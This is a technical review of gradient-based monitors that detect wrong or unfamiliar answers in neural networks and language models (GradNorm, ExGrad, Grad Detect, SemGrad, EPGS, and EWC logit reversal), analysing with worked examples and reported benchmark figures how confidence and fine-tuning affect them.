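The clearest demonstration that loss gradients vanish after training comes from continual learning, where a network learns several tasks in turn and must avoid forgetting the earlier ones. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a standard method for this, estimates the Fisher information of every weight after each task and uses it as an importance score. While the network learns the next task, EWC penalises changes to each weight in proportion to its score.

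*Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) shows that EWC's importance score for a last-layer weight is the average of the squared prediction error, (*p*ₖ − *y*ₖ)², times the squared input. EWC computes this score on the training examples just after the network has learned them, when many of the errors are close to zero. An error of 0.01 contributes a factor of only 0.0001, so the better the network has learned a task, the less EWC protects the weights that the task depends on.

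Logit reversal, a proposed fix, changes the sign of every logit before the softmax while EWC computes the scores. The network's actual predictions stay the same. If there are two options and the network gives the correct one a probability of *p* = 0.99, reversal changes that probability to 0.01 for the score calculation. The error becomes 0.99, and its square is about 0.98.

Liu and Chang tested the effect on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They took the training images of one class and added up the importance of the last-layer weights for that class. The total was 0.219 with EWC and 41.38 with logit reversal.

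They also compared the methods on image classification with no stored examples from earlier tasks. The table gives the percentage accuracy over all classes after the last task. Online EWC accumulates the same kind of scores with a decay factor. Memory Aware Synapses (MAS) instead measures how much each weight affects the length of the logit vector, without a softmax.

| Benchmark | EWC | Online EWC | MAS | Logit reversal |
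|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 50 classes and then 5 tasks | 14.6 | 29.7 | 35.4 | 50.2 |
| ImageNet-Subset, 50 classes and then 10 tasks | 5.8 | 16.1 | 13.7 | 58.9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 100 classes and then 5 tasks | 9.7 | 27.0 | 25.5 | 38.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 20 equal tasks | 5.3 | 11.0 | 7.4 | 12.1 |

Logit reversal also helped a model that learned four tasks combining images and text. The model's accuracy on the first task started at about 68% and fell to 18.7% with EWC, but only to 33.6% with logit reversal. Accuracy on the newest task was almost the same with both methods, so the extra protection didn't interfere with learning.

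Vanishing gradients probably don't explain all of EWC's weakness. Online EWC has the same problem but does two to three times as well as plain EWC in all four rows. Liu and Chang's pseudocode also squares the combined gradient of a batch, the shortcut that van de Ven criticises, so some scores may be small because gradients from different examples cancel out.

Small scores can also remain useful. Van de Ven tried a wide range of penalty strengths on handwritten digits split into five tasks. The batch shortcut needed a penalty orders of magnitude stronger than the exact Fisher information, but each reached 99.1% accuracy at its best strength, compared with 85.4% without EWC. His tests were easier than Liu and Chang's because the network had a separate output layer for each task. Even in Liu and Chang's example, EWC's reduced score for the correct class was still the highest of the five classes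 they list, and the next highest was 0.136.

MAS scores don't vanish, but they can be high even for an irrelevant class. On the same images, they were 18.08 for that class and 25.48 for the correct one. Large negative logits inflate the scores even though such logits hardly affect the prediction.

Logit reversal suits EWC, which has to identify the weights a correct prediction depends on. It would be less useful for a reliability monitor. When there are two options and the model's own answer is used as the label, the reversed gradient on the answer's logit has size *p*, the probability the model gave that answer. An answer given with probability 0.99 therefore scores 0.99 whether it is right or wrong.

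### When shrinking harms a monitor

Premise 5 says that a monitor can no longer separate right answers from wrong ones once its readings shrink. These made-up own-answer gradients, for two wrong answers and three right ones, show why that doesn't follow:

| Case | Wrong answers | Right answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.35, 0.30 | 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 | 1 |
| A hundredth of the size | 0.0035, 0.0030 | 0.0020, 0.0010, 0.0005 | 1 |
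| The same small values in bfloat16 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| Right and wrong answers mixed | 0.020, 0.001 | 0.030, 0.010, 0.0005 | 0.5 |

AUROC depends only on how scores are ranked, so dividing every score by 100 doesn't change it. Scaling up the logits can also shrink the gradients without changing their order. Suppose there are two options, and the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.6 and a right one 0.9. Multiplying the logits by 5 raises these probabilities to 0.88 and 0.99998. The own-answer gradients fall from 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.12 and 0.00002, so the wrong answer still has the larger gradient, by a much larger ratio. Scaling the logits can never change the order when there are two options, but it can when there are more, because the result also depends on how the other options share the remaining probability.

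A fixed threshold of 0.25 catches both wrong answers on the base model and neither after the shrinkage, although the AUROC is the same. Lowering the threshold to 0.0025 fixes this if all questions come from the tuned domain. But suppose the system also answers general questions, on which the gradients haven't shrunk. A wrong general answer scores 0.35 and a right one 0.10, while a wrong domain answer scores 0.0035 and a right one 0.0010. The ranking is perfect within each group, but the AUROC for all four answers together is 0.75. Any threshold low enough to catch the wrong domain answer also flags the right general one, so the operator would need a separate threshold for each domain.

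In bfloat16, all five of the small scores round to zero, so their ranking is lost. Ties count as half in the AUROC, so it falls to 0.5. Rounding can also change the order of scores that don't round to zero. Yu and colleagues put the largest rounding error in 16-bit arithmetic at about 0.001, which is up to 10% of a gradient of 0.01 and up to 100% of a gradient of 0.001. More precise arithmetic can restore a ranking lost to rounding.

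In the table's last row, the model has become as confident in some wrong answers as in right ones, so no threshold or number format can separate them. Premise 5 is therefore false as a general claim. Fine-tuning does lasting damage to an own-answer monitor only if it makes the model about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

### How little the last layer adds to confidence

Some monitors save computation by using only the last layer's gradient. When the label is the model's own answer, the norm of this gradient is the length of the error vector times the length of the layer's input, *h*. For two options with separate weights, it is √2 × (1 − *p*) × ‖*h*‖, where *p* is the probability the model gives its answer. Many language models normalise *h* just before the last layer, which keeps its length roughly constant. The monitor then ranks answers almost exactly as 1 − *p*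 would, and computing 1 − *p* requires no backward pass.

Variation in the length of *h* can make the ranking worse. Suppose the film-review classifier, after its one training step, gets a review with six positive words and four negative ones, twice as many of each as before. It predicts "positive" with a probability of 0.79, up from 0.67 for the shorter review. But the length of *h* is now 7.28, so the gradient norm rises from 1.24 to 1.50. The monitor ranks the more confident prediction as less reliable only because the review is longer.

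With many options, the length of the error vector also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other options. At *p* = 0.6, the length is 0.57 if one other option has all of the remaining 0.4, and about 0.40 if a thousand options split it equally. This information may be useful, but the output probabilities already contain it.

Any information in the gradient beyond the output probabilities must come from its other factor, the gradient of the logit margin with respect to the network's weights. With two options, dividing the own-answer gradient by 1 − *p* isolates this factor, as long as 1 − *p* hasn't rounded to zero. The margin gradient can stay large however confident the model becomes.

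## The gradients that monitors read

Premise 4 is that monitors read the same gradient that training shrinks. Monitors differ in the label they use, what they take the gradient with respect to, and whether they keep the gradient's length or its direction, so the premise can hold for some monitors but not others.

### GradNorm grows with confidence

Gradient-based monitors were first built for image classifiers. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) introduced GradNorm to detect images unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

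GradNorm doesn't use the model's answer as the label. It computes the loss against a uniform target, which gives each of the *C* classes a probability of 1/*C*, and takes the gradient with respect to the last layer's weights. For class *k*, this gradient is the error, *p*ₖ − 1/*C*, times the layer's input *h*. Adding up the absolute values of all the entries gives

score = (sum of |*h*ᵢ|) × (sum of |*p*ₖ − 1/*C*|).

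The second factor is 0 when the model gives every class the same probability and approaches 2 when it is certain, so confidence raises the score. A high score means the image is familiar.

Huang and colleagues tested GradNorm on a network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, using four sets of unfamiliar photographs. Its average AUROC, the chance that a familiar image scores higher than an unfamiliar one, was 0.863. Using the model's top probability as the score gave 0.793. The best earlier method, energy, gave 0.827. Its score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits.

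Huang and colleagues also tried the model's predicted class as the label, which changes the second factor to 2(1 − *p*). This reversed the trend, and familiar images had the smaller gradients. They expected this because training explicitly minimises that loss on familiar images. The result supports premise 4 for monitors that use the model's own answer as the label.

The own-answer version was also a poor detector. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ImageNet images, it accepted about 95% of the unfamiliar images in SUN, a set of scene photographs, which is no better than guessing. GradNorm accepted 46%. Vanishing gradients can explain only part of this. Familiar images tended to have both a larger *h* and a more confident prediction. Both scores multiply *h* by a second factor, which rises with confidence in GradNorm but falls with it in the own-answer score, so the own-answer score's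 two factors partly cancel.

As a model becomes more confident, GradNorm's second factor levels off near its maximum instead of vanishing. Suppose there are 1,000 classes and the other classes share the remaining probability equally. As *p* goes from 0.99 to 0.9999, 1 − *p* falls by a factor of 100, but the second factor rises only from 1.978 to 1.998. If fine-tuning made a model nearly certain of everything in its domain, small differences in *h* would outweigh the remaining differences in confidence. A confident error would also get a high score, which is treated as safe under GradNorm.

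### Whether these scores need gradients at all

Both factors of GradNorm are available after the forward pass, so the score can be computed without a gradient. Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) built on this in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* to look for simpler scores that work as well. They tested all six ways of choosing one of three small image datasets as familiar and another as unfamiliar. GradNorm's average AUROC was 0.906, and its second factor alone reached 0.935.

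On the ImageNet tests, the size of *h* did matter. Even there, multiplying it by the energy score gave 0.879, against 0.864 for GradNorm.

Igoe and colleagues also proposed a gradient score of their own, ExGrad. It draws labels from the model's own predictions and averages the resulting gradient norms. For the last layer this equals

score = 2 × (sum of |*h*ᵢ|) × (sum of *p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ)),

which shrinks as confidence rises. ExGrad did well on the small datasets (0.925) but badly on ImageNet (0.694), where the output factor alone reached 0.799. This is probably the same clash between a rising and a falling factor.

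They also challenged Lee and AlRegib's idea that an unfamiliar input produces large gradients because the network would have to learn new features to represent it. Huang and colleagues expected smaller gradients on unfamiliar inputs, although both groups computed the loss against a uniform target. Lee and AlRegib's method could still work because they trained a classifier on the gradients, and it could learn whether larger or smaller gradients indicated an unfamiliar input.

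If the new-features idea were right, gradients from the whole network would outperform those from the last layer, since most of the network extracts features. Igoe and colleagues designed a score to favour this idea by adding one training image from each class to the loss, so that the network couldn't fit the new image in isolation. The last layer's gradients scored 0.925 and the whole network's scored 0.787.

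For last-layer gradients, the critique follows from algebra and applies to any monitor that uses them. It is stronger for language models than for image classifiers, because many language models normalise *h*, which leaves little besides the output probabilities. For deeper layers, the evidence is only experimental and comes from small image classifiers tested on unfamiliar inputs. It doesn't show whether deep gradients can reveal a confident error on a familiar question.

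### The squared gradient norm as epistemic uncertainty

Grünefeld and colleagues derive their monitor from statistics. A finite training set never fully determines a model's weights, because many settings of the weights fit the data about equally well. If those settings give different answers to a question, the model has high epistemic uncertainty, meaning it hasn't learned enough to settle the question and more data could help.

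Let θ* be the trained weights, θ another plausible setting, and *g* the gradient of the answer's probability at θ*. If θ is close to θ*, then

*p*(θ) ≈ *p*(θ*) + *g* · (θ − θ*).

The first term is the same for every θ, so all the variation comes from the second. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the weights, which records how much each one varies and which ones vary together, then

variance of *p* ≈ *g*ᵀΣ*g*.

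This approximation is called the delta method. For a model with a billion weights, Σ has 10¹⁸ entries, and estimating it takes training data that developers rarely release. Grünefeld and colleagues therefore assume that the weights vary independently and all have the same variance, σ², which leaves

variance of *p* ≈ σ²‖*g*‖².

Since σ² is the same for every answer a model gives, it doesn't affect the ranking and is set to 1. The score is the squared gradient norm, and a large value means the answer is risky. For an answer of several tokens, the monitor averages the tokens' probabilities and takes the gradient of the average.

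After its one training step, the film-review classifier gives the review a probability *p* of 0.67, and *g* has length *p*(1 − *p*) × 3.74, or 0.83. If each weight has a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard deviation of *p* is 0.083. If the classifier gave the same review a probability of 0.99, the length of *g* would be 0.037 and the standard deviation of *p* would be 0.0037.

So this score shrinks as confidence rises, and premise 4 holds almost exactly for it. The gradient of a token's probability is −*p* times the gradient of its own-answer loss, and *p* is close to 1 for a confident answer.

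In the Bayesian account, training on more domain text reduces epistemic uncertainty partly by narrowing the range of plausible weights. Σ represents that range, but the method replaces Σ with a constant, so fine-tuning can change the score only through *g*.

Grünefeld and colleagues defend the constant by showing that a bad estimate of Σ can be worse. They trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into 20 categories, then made several estimates of Σ, each from posts in one topic area, such as science or computers. Each estimate understated the uncertainty most on its own area. The constant, which assumes equal variances, had a rank correlation of 0.979 with the ranking from the full data, compared with 0.920 to 0.962 for the one-topic estimates.

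They even count shrinking gradients as an advantage, citing earlier work in which ordinary training tends to reduce the gradient norms of individual examples. The score should then be low where the model has learned well and high where it hasn't. This argument relies on premise 3 but leaves out the concern about errors.

#### Checks against sampling

On toy problems, researchers can sample many plausible settings of the weights and measure directly how much the predictions vary. Grünefeld and colleagues did this for six small classification tasks. The rank correlation between the measured variance and the squared gradient norm was between 0.91 and 0.99 in four of them, 0.68 for an XOR pattern, and 0.44 for two classes arranged in concentric rings.

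They also varied the network's size on the rings task. The correlation was 0.97 with 12 weights, fell as low as 0.66 with about 17,000, and recovered to 0.87 with about a million. On another task, where the reference method needed less computation but was less exact, the correlation stayed at 0.96 or above up to 67 million weights. They interpret the recovery as a sign that the equal-variance assumption improves with scale. The language models they tested are between ten and a few hundred times larger than the largest of these networks.

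These checks are evidence that the score measures how much a prediction depends on the exact weights, but they don't show that wrong answers have higher scores.

#### Results on questions

Grünefeld and colleagues tested that separately with four language models. TriviaQA consists of factual questions written by trivia enthusiasts. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as one about what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The table gives the average AUROC for predicting whether an answer is correct. "Output variance" is *p*(1 − *p*) averaged over tokens. Semantic entropy measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers vary, and P(True) prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is right.

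| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient norm | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Output variance | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Both together | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.55 |

The gradient norm alone performed close to chance. Adding it to the output variance raised the AUROC by 0.027 on TruthfulQA and by a statistically insignificant 0.006 on TriviaQA. The gradient norm's clearest advantage is speed. It took 0.06 to 0.15 seconds per answer, while the other methods that Grünefeld and colleagues timed took 3 to 11 seconds.

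Their explanation for TriviaQA is that a model can memorise a distorted fact as firmly as a true one, so plausible settings of the weights all give the same wrong answer. That would be a problem for gradient monitors in general, because the main argument for computing gradients is that they might catch confident errors. Here they failed to catch them, even without domain fine-tuning.

#### Moving the monitor to another model

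To turn scores into predictions, Grünefeld and colleagues fitted a logistic regression on answers labelled right or wrong. They also fitted one on three of the models and applied it to the fourth:

| Model | TriviaQA, fitted on the same model | TriviaQA, fitted on the other three | TruthfulQA, fitted on the same model | TruthfulQA, fitted on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
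| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| OLMo 1B | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Phi-4 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.37 |

A logistic regression on a single number can only keep the order of the scores or reverse it. In five of the eight comparisons, the two AUROCs add up to exactly 1, as they would if the borrowed classifier reversed the ranking. Dividing each score by the squared length of the model's weight vector didn't help.

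This could be true even if wrong answers have larger gradients in every model. If the more accurate models also have larger gradients overall, a classifier fitted on the pooled answers could learn that large gradients go with right answers, and it would then fail on each model separately.

Fine-tuning also changes a model's gradient scale and accuracy. It changes a model far less than switching from Llama to Phi-4 does, so the reversal may never occur in practice. But an operator who pools labelled answers from before and after tuning, or from general and domain questions, risks the same mistake.

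### Grad Detect compares directions

Kamat and colleagues discard the gradient's length. They append a fixed reply to the question, either "Sure" or "Unfortunately", and compute the loss on that reply. In each layer, they take the gradient with respect to one weight matrix, the feed-forward block's down-projection, which compresses the block's result before passing it on.

The monitor needs labelled examples. Kamat and colleagues first average the gradients of questions that the model answered correctly, of questions it answered incorrectly, and of questions it declined to answer. This gives three reference gradients per layer for each fixed reply. For a new question with gradient *G* and a reference *R*, the feature is the cosine similarity,

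(*G* · *R*) / (‖*G*‖ ‖*R*‖),

which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A small neural network trained on labelled questions turns the similarities from all the layers into a prediction. No single number is high for safe or risky answers.

On TriviaQA, the gradient-based signal separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.86 across eleven models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The AUROC was 0.73 to 0.79 for the model's top probability and 0.74 to 0.81 for semantic entropy.

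Shrinking gradients shouldn't hurt this monitor much. Dividing *G* by 100 leaves the cosine unchanged, unless rounding destroys some of the entries. The gradient is also unlikely to shrink. "Sure" is an improbable reply to a trivia question, so its prediction error stays large no matter how confident the model is in its real answer. Premise 4 is therefore false here, except possibly for a model tuned on responses that begin with "Sure".

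Fine-tuning could still damage Grad Detect by rotating the gradients away from the method's references, which are directions in one model's weight space. An operator would probably have to compute new references and retrain the classifier after tuning.

Since the loss covers only the fixed reply, the calculation doesn't use the model's actual answer. Grad Detect predicts whether the model is likely to get the question right, so a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question get the same score. Kamat and colleagues avoided this problem by having the model always pick its most probable token, so that each question had one answer.

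It is also unclear how much of the success comes from gradients. The two fixed replies have very different meanings, yet accuracy varied by no more than two percentage points across all combinations of replies and references. This suggests that the signal comes mainly from the model's representation of the question, which is already present in the activations. Kamat and colleagues compared Grad Detect with a classifier trained on activations, which reached only 0.69 to 0.77. But that classifier used only the last layer, while Grad Detect used all of them.

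The AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.80 to 0.86, surprisingly close to the TriviaQA result, even though balancing and splitting TruthfulQA's 817 questions leaves at most about 400 to train the classifier on. With so few examples, the result needs to be replicated.

### SemGrad takes gradients with respect to hidden states

*Gradients with Respect to Semantics Preserving Embeddings Tell the Uncertainty* (2026) starts from a problem with weight gradients that the biased coin also illustrates. If a question has several right answers, even a perfect model has a large gradient on whichever one it gives, so a large norm may come from the question rather than from a gap in what the model has learned.

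The proposed alternative, SemGrad, estimates how much the answer would change if the question's meaning shifted slightly. A model that has learned the answer should give it however the question is worded. SemGrad therefore takes the gradient with respect to hidden states, the vectors that represent the text inside the network.

It needs hidden states that capture meaning instead of wording. To find them, the paper compares how similar the states are for paraphrases of one question with how similar they are for different questions. The gap was widest at one particular token near the end of the prompt, the same one on every dataset for a given model, and mostly in the upper half of the layers. SemGrad uses the states at that token from the upper half, except the last layer:

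score = average absolute value of the gradient of (*w*₁ ln *p*₁ + *w*₂ ln *p*₂ + …).

Here *p*ₜ is the probability of the answer's *t*-th token, and *w*ₜ is the entropy of the model's prediction at that point, which is high when many tokens are plausible. Predictable tokens, such as the endings of words, therefore get little weight. A large score means the answer is risky.

The paper also tests two versions that use the last layer's weights instead: ParaGrad, with the same entropy weights, and an adaptation of ExGrad without them that uses the model's own answer as the label. These are the AUROCs averaged over three instruction-tuned models with 4 to 12 billion parameters:

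| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer (no gradient) | 0.838 | 0.605 |
| ExGrad | 0.834 | 0.641 |
| ParaGrad | 0.848 | 0.670 |
| SemGrad | 0.825 | 0.703 |

On TriviaQA, ExGrad did no better than the answer's probability, as the algebra of the last layer predicts. SemGrad did slightly worse there, but on TruthfulQA, where many questions have several acceptable answers, it beat the probability by almost 0.10.

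Training adjusts weights, whereas SemGrad uses gradients on hidden states, so premise 4 is not literally true of it. This difference offers little protection in practice, because the gradient on a hidden state contains the same factor 1 − *p* as every other own-answer gradient. SemGrad's entropy weight also shrinks as *p* approaches 1. With two options, raising *p* from 0.6 to 0.99 reduces 1 − *p* by a factor of 40 and the entropy by a factor of 12, from 0.673 to 0.056. If the sensitivity of the logit margin stays the same, the score falls by a factor of about 480. Because high confidence shrinks both factors, a confident error looks very safe.

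The paper's best overall method, HybridGrad, combines SemGrad with ParaGrad, weighting ParaGrad by *e* to the power of minus the average entropy. That weight is 51% at an entropy of 0.673 and 95% at 0.056. Fine-tuning that makes a model more confident in its domain would therefore shift HybridGrad towards ParaGrad, the last-layer gradient, which provides little information beyond the output probabilities.

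### What confidence does to each monitor

| Monitor | Label | Gradient with respect to | A large value means | As confidence rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | Uniform target | Last-layer weights | Familiar | Grows towards a ceiling |
| ExGrad | Drawn from the model's predictions, or its own answer | Last-layer or all weights | Risky | Shrinks |
| Squared norm | Own answer | All weights | Risky | Shrinks |
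| Grad Detect | Fixed reply | One matrix in each layer | Depends on direction | Little direct effect |
| SemGrad | Own answer | Hidden states | Risky | Shrinks, twice over |

Premise 4 is true of the squared norm, of ExGrad with the model's own answer as the label, and, in effect, of SemGrad. It is false of GradNorm and Grad Detect. If a monitor that shrinks ranks answers in the same order as plain confidence does, fine-tuning will damage it exactly as much as it damages confidence.

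### Why the results on TriviaQA range from 0.52 to 0.86

Grad Detect's use of gradient direction and labelled training data probably helps explain its higher scores. Neither is necessary for high scores, though, since ExGrad and ParaGrad use only the gradient norm and no labels and still reached 0.80 to 0.86 on individual models. Grünefeld and colleagues also fit a classifier to labelled answers, but it had little to learn from only one or two numbers per answer.

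Most of the gap between the gradient monitors may instead come from the set-up, because scores for semantic entropy, which uses no gradients, also vary between papers. On TriviaQA, it scored 0.55 in Grünefeld et al., 0.74 to 0.81 in Kamat et al., and 0.76 to 0.83 in the SemGrad paper.

The set-ups differ in several ways. Grünefeld and colleagues used models compressed to low precision, one of them with only a billion parameters. Both they and Kamat and colleagues had a language model grade the answers, while the SemGrad paper used BEM, a smaller model built to judge whether two answers are equivalent. Kamat and colleagues also removed the questions that a model declined to answer and balanced the numbers of right and wrong answers, though the balancing shouldn't affect the AUROC much.

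The choice of gradient may matter too. The squared norm uses the gradient of the probability, which has a factor of *p*(1 − *p*). This factor is 0.09 both at *p* = 0.9 and at *p* = 0.1. When a model lacks information about the person in the question, even the most probable first token of a name can have a probability of 0.1. A monitor should flag such a token, but the token adds no more to the score than one with a probability of 0.9. With the gradient of the loss, the factor is 0.1 at *p* = 0.9 and 0.9 at *p* = 0.1, so the less probable token counts for more. Output variance has the same flaw as the squared norm, which may be why it reached only 0.60. This is still a guess, because nobody has run both gradients on the same models and answers.

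Comparing each monitor with a confidence score from the same experiment is fairer than comparing the raw figures. On TriviaQA, the squared norm added 0.006 to output variance, ExGrad was 0.005 below the answer's probability, and ParaGrad was 0.010 above it. Grad Detect beat the top probability by 0.07 to 0.08 on every model. On factual questions, unsupervised gradient norms have mostly duplicated the information in the output probabilities. The one large gain came from Grad Detect, which compares gradient directions and learns from labels.

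### Whether relevant training data uses up the signal

Grünefeld and colleagues found that on TruthfulQA, the squared gradient norm was less informative than output variance for both Llama models (0.51 against 0.61, and 0.53 against 0.69), but more informative for OLMo (0.53 against 0.51) and Phi-4 (0.63 against 0.59). They suggest that the difference comes from training data, because a model that has seen more relevant data has less epistemic uncertainty left for the monitor to use. If so, fine-tuning on a domain should weaken the gradient signal there.

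The evidence for this is limited. It comes from only four models, and the difference for OLMo is much smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The models also differ in size and design, and Grünefeld and colleagues didn't measure how much relevant text each had seen. The pattern doesn't hold on TriviaQA, where the gradient norm worked best for Llama 2 (0.60) and worst for Phi-4 (0.42).

Comparisons between smaller and larger models don't settle the question either. Larger models generally know more, yet Grad Detect's AUROC on TriviaQA rose with size in every model family that Kamat and colleagues tested at several sizes, from 0.81 or 0.82 for the smallest models to 0.86 for the largest. GradNorm's average instead fell from 0.842 for the smallest image network that Huang and colleagues tried to 0.789 for the largest, a drop they attribute to overparameterisation.

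The mechanism is still plausible. If a model has learned nearly everything relevant, its remaining errors may come from facts it memorised wrongly, and the squared norm did badly on questions where such errors are likely. But a difference in AUROC between models could be due to any other difference between them. To isolate the effect of relevant data, we would need to measure the same model on the same questions before and after it trains on that data.

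## Flat minima, memorised errors and curvature signals

Two answers can both have a loss gradient near zero even though a small change in the weights changes the loss much more for one than for the other. Curvature measures this sensitivity, so it might distinguish knowledge from error after the gradient has become too small to do so.

### Flat and sharp minima

Near a minimum of the loss on one answer, the loss is roughly a parabola as a function of a single weight. The gradient at the minimum is zero, whatever the curvature. If the second derivative is 1, moving the weight by 0.1 from the minimum raises the loss by 0.005 and produces a gradient of 0.1. If the second derivative is 100, the same move raises the loss by 0.5 and produces a gradient of 10.

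With many weights, the second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian, *H*. For a small shift ν in the weights,

gradient after the shift ≈ gradient before the shift + *H*ν.

The gradient before the shift is zero at a minimum, so only *H*ν remains. The top eigenvalue of *H* is the curvature in the most curved direction, and the trace of *H* is the sum of the curvatures for all the weights. A minimum is sharp if these numbers are large and flat if they are small.

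Interest in flat minima comes from research on whole networks. The argument is that new data has a slightly different loss surface from the training data, and that this difference raises the loss a little in a wide basin but a lot in a narrow one. Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, describes this argument as a motivation for many training methods, then criticises it. Flatness in this sense is one number per network, whereas a monitor needs a number for each answer.

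### Embedding-perturbed gradient sensitivity

Liew and colleagues apply the idea to single answers. A model can learn who directed *Inception* from many texts that mention it in different ways. They hypothesise that such a fact rests on many overlapping features and so sits in a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights don't disturb it much. They target "stubborn hallucinations", wrong answers that the model gives confidently and repeatedly. They expect these to come from memorising sparse or noisy patterns and to sit in sharp minima, where a small change to the weights could undo them.

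Computing the full Hessian of a language model is impractical, so their monitor, embedding-perturbed gradient sensitivity (EPGS), looks for sharpness indirectly:

1. The model answers the question, and a separate program finds the main named entity in the answer, such as "Christopher Nolan". The monitor uses the model's own answer as the label but computes the loss only on the entity's tokens.
2. It adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the question's embeddings.
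3. It computes the gradient on the weights of the last transformer block (the last full layer before the output layer) for the clean question, *g*, and for the noisy one, *g*′.

The score is

*S* = ‖*g*‖ × (1 − cos(*g*, *g*′)),

and a high score means the answer is risky. For example, Llama-3 correctly named the troposphere as the lowest level of the atmosphere, with a score of 19.5. It wrongly named Oracle as the world's first teletext service (the answer was Ceefax), with a score of 87.3.

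The mask matters most when the answer is a full sentence. Without it, Llama-2's AUROC on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, fell from 0.695 to 0.613. Ordinary words such as "was" have small gradients that dilute the signal from the entity.

#### From noise in the question to curvature in the weights

The noise changes the last block's input *h* by Δ*h*, so a layer with weights *W* outputs *W*(*h* + Δ*h*). Changing the weights by ν = *W*Δ*h h*ᵀ/‖*h*‖² would produce the same output from the clean input. Liew and colleagues conclude that the gradient for the noisy question is approximately *H*ν, whose length is at most the top eigenvalue of *H* times ‖ν‖.

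This is only an upper limit, so a flat minimum guarantees a small gradient, but a sharp minimum can also give a small gradient if ν points in a flat direction. The approximation also requires the noise to be small. *FAM* (2023) describes a related result in which robustness to small changes in a layer's features exactly matches a measure of flatness, but only if those changes leave the correct label the same.

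The default noise adds up over the thousands of entries in an embedding, to 8 times the length of the original embeddings in Llama-2, 14 times in Llama-3 and 47 times in Mistral. Liew and colleagues argue that sharpness must be a large-scale feature of the loss surface, since the AUROC varies by less than 2% across noise levels. Their figures support this for TriviaQA but not for Llama-2 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. There the AUROC was 0.785, 0.738, 0.692 and 0.798 at noise levels of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1.

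Changing the kind of perturbation made little difference on TriviaQA either. Adding the sentence "I just drank a coffee" to the prompt gave an AUROC of 0.760 for Llama-2 and 0.809 for Llama-3, compared with 0.763 and 0.813 for noise. One possible reason is that the clean gradient norm, which doesn't depend on the perturbation, provides most of the predictive power, but none of the ablations tests the norm alone.

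### Results on all answers and on consistent ones

Liew and colleagues compared EPGS with six other scores, including semantic entropy, P(False) (a relative of P(True)) and two methods that analyse hidden states. They also built a subset of consistent answers by sampling five replies to each question and keeping the questions whose replies agreed in meaning. The table gives the AUROC of EPGS and of the best other score in each case.

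| Model and dataset | All: best other | All: EPGS | Consistent: best other | Consistent: EPGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, TriviaQA | 0.731 | 0.763 | 0.687 | 0.698 |
| Llama-2 7B, SQuAD | 0.682 | 0.692 | 0.622 | 0.737 |
| Llama-2 7B, Natural Questions | 0.690 | 0.695 | 0.675 | 0.702 |
| Llama-3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.723 | 0.813 | 0.695 | 0.719 |
| Llama-3 8B, SQuAD | 0.678 | 0.774 | 0.664 | 0.782 |
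| Llama-3 8B, Natural Questions | 0.697 | 0.771 | 0.761 | 0.766 |

EPGS scored highest in every row, but on consistent answers its lead was large only on SQuAD and at most 0.03 elsewhere. It did best on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, scoring 0.89 to 0.97 across three models.

These results depend on how the answers were graded. In the test on all questions, EPGS came first in all 12 combinations of model and dataset with BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning to the reference answer. It came first in 6 with SQuAD-F1, which measures word overlap. Liew and colleagues fairly criticise SQuAD-F1 for penalising correct paraphrases, but BERTScore can give a high mark to a wrong name that resembles the right one.

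Confidence still varies within the consistent subset. For Llama-3 on Natural Questions, a version of semantic entropy scored 0.761 on this subset, but it would have scored 0.5 if all the answers had been equally consistent. Some of EPGS's success could therefore come from differences in confidence.

### The clean gradient can erase the score

The theory behind EPGS assumes that the clean gradient is zero, yet the score multiplies by its norm. Since 1 minus a cosine is at most 2, the score can never exceed twice the clean norm. In the example below, noise always adds the same vector, of length 1 and at right angles to the clean gradient:

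| Clean gradient norm | Cosine | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.293 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.090 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0 | set to 0 | 0 |

The curvature effect is the same in every row, but the score rises and then falls to zero as the clean gradient shrinks. The theorem would justify a different score, the length of *g*′ − *g*, which is 1 in every row.

The gradient is zero at the bottom of any basin, however steep its sides, so steepness alone can't give a stubborn error the large clean norm that Liew and colleagues expect from it. Real answers produce a signal because their probability is below 1, which means they aren't exactly at the bottom.

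For a one-token answer with two options, the formula for the own-answer gradient separates the parts of the score that depend on confidence from those that don't. Let *u* be the gradient of the logit margin for the clean question and *u*′ the same for the noisy one. Then *g* = −(1 − *p*)*u*. The noisy gradient has the same form, and a cosine ignores positive scale factors, so

*S* = (1 − *p*) × ‖*u*‖ × (1 − cos(*u*, *u*′)).

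If fine-tuning raises *p* from 0.9 to 0.999 without changing *u* and *u*′, the score falls to a hundredth of what it was, but the cosine stays the same. With more options or several tokens, the cosine can also change as the mix of competing tokens changes.

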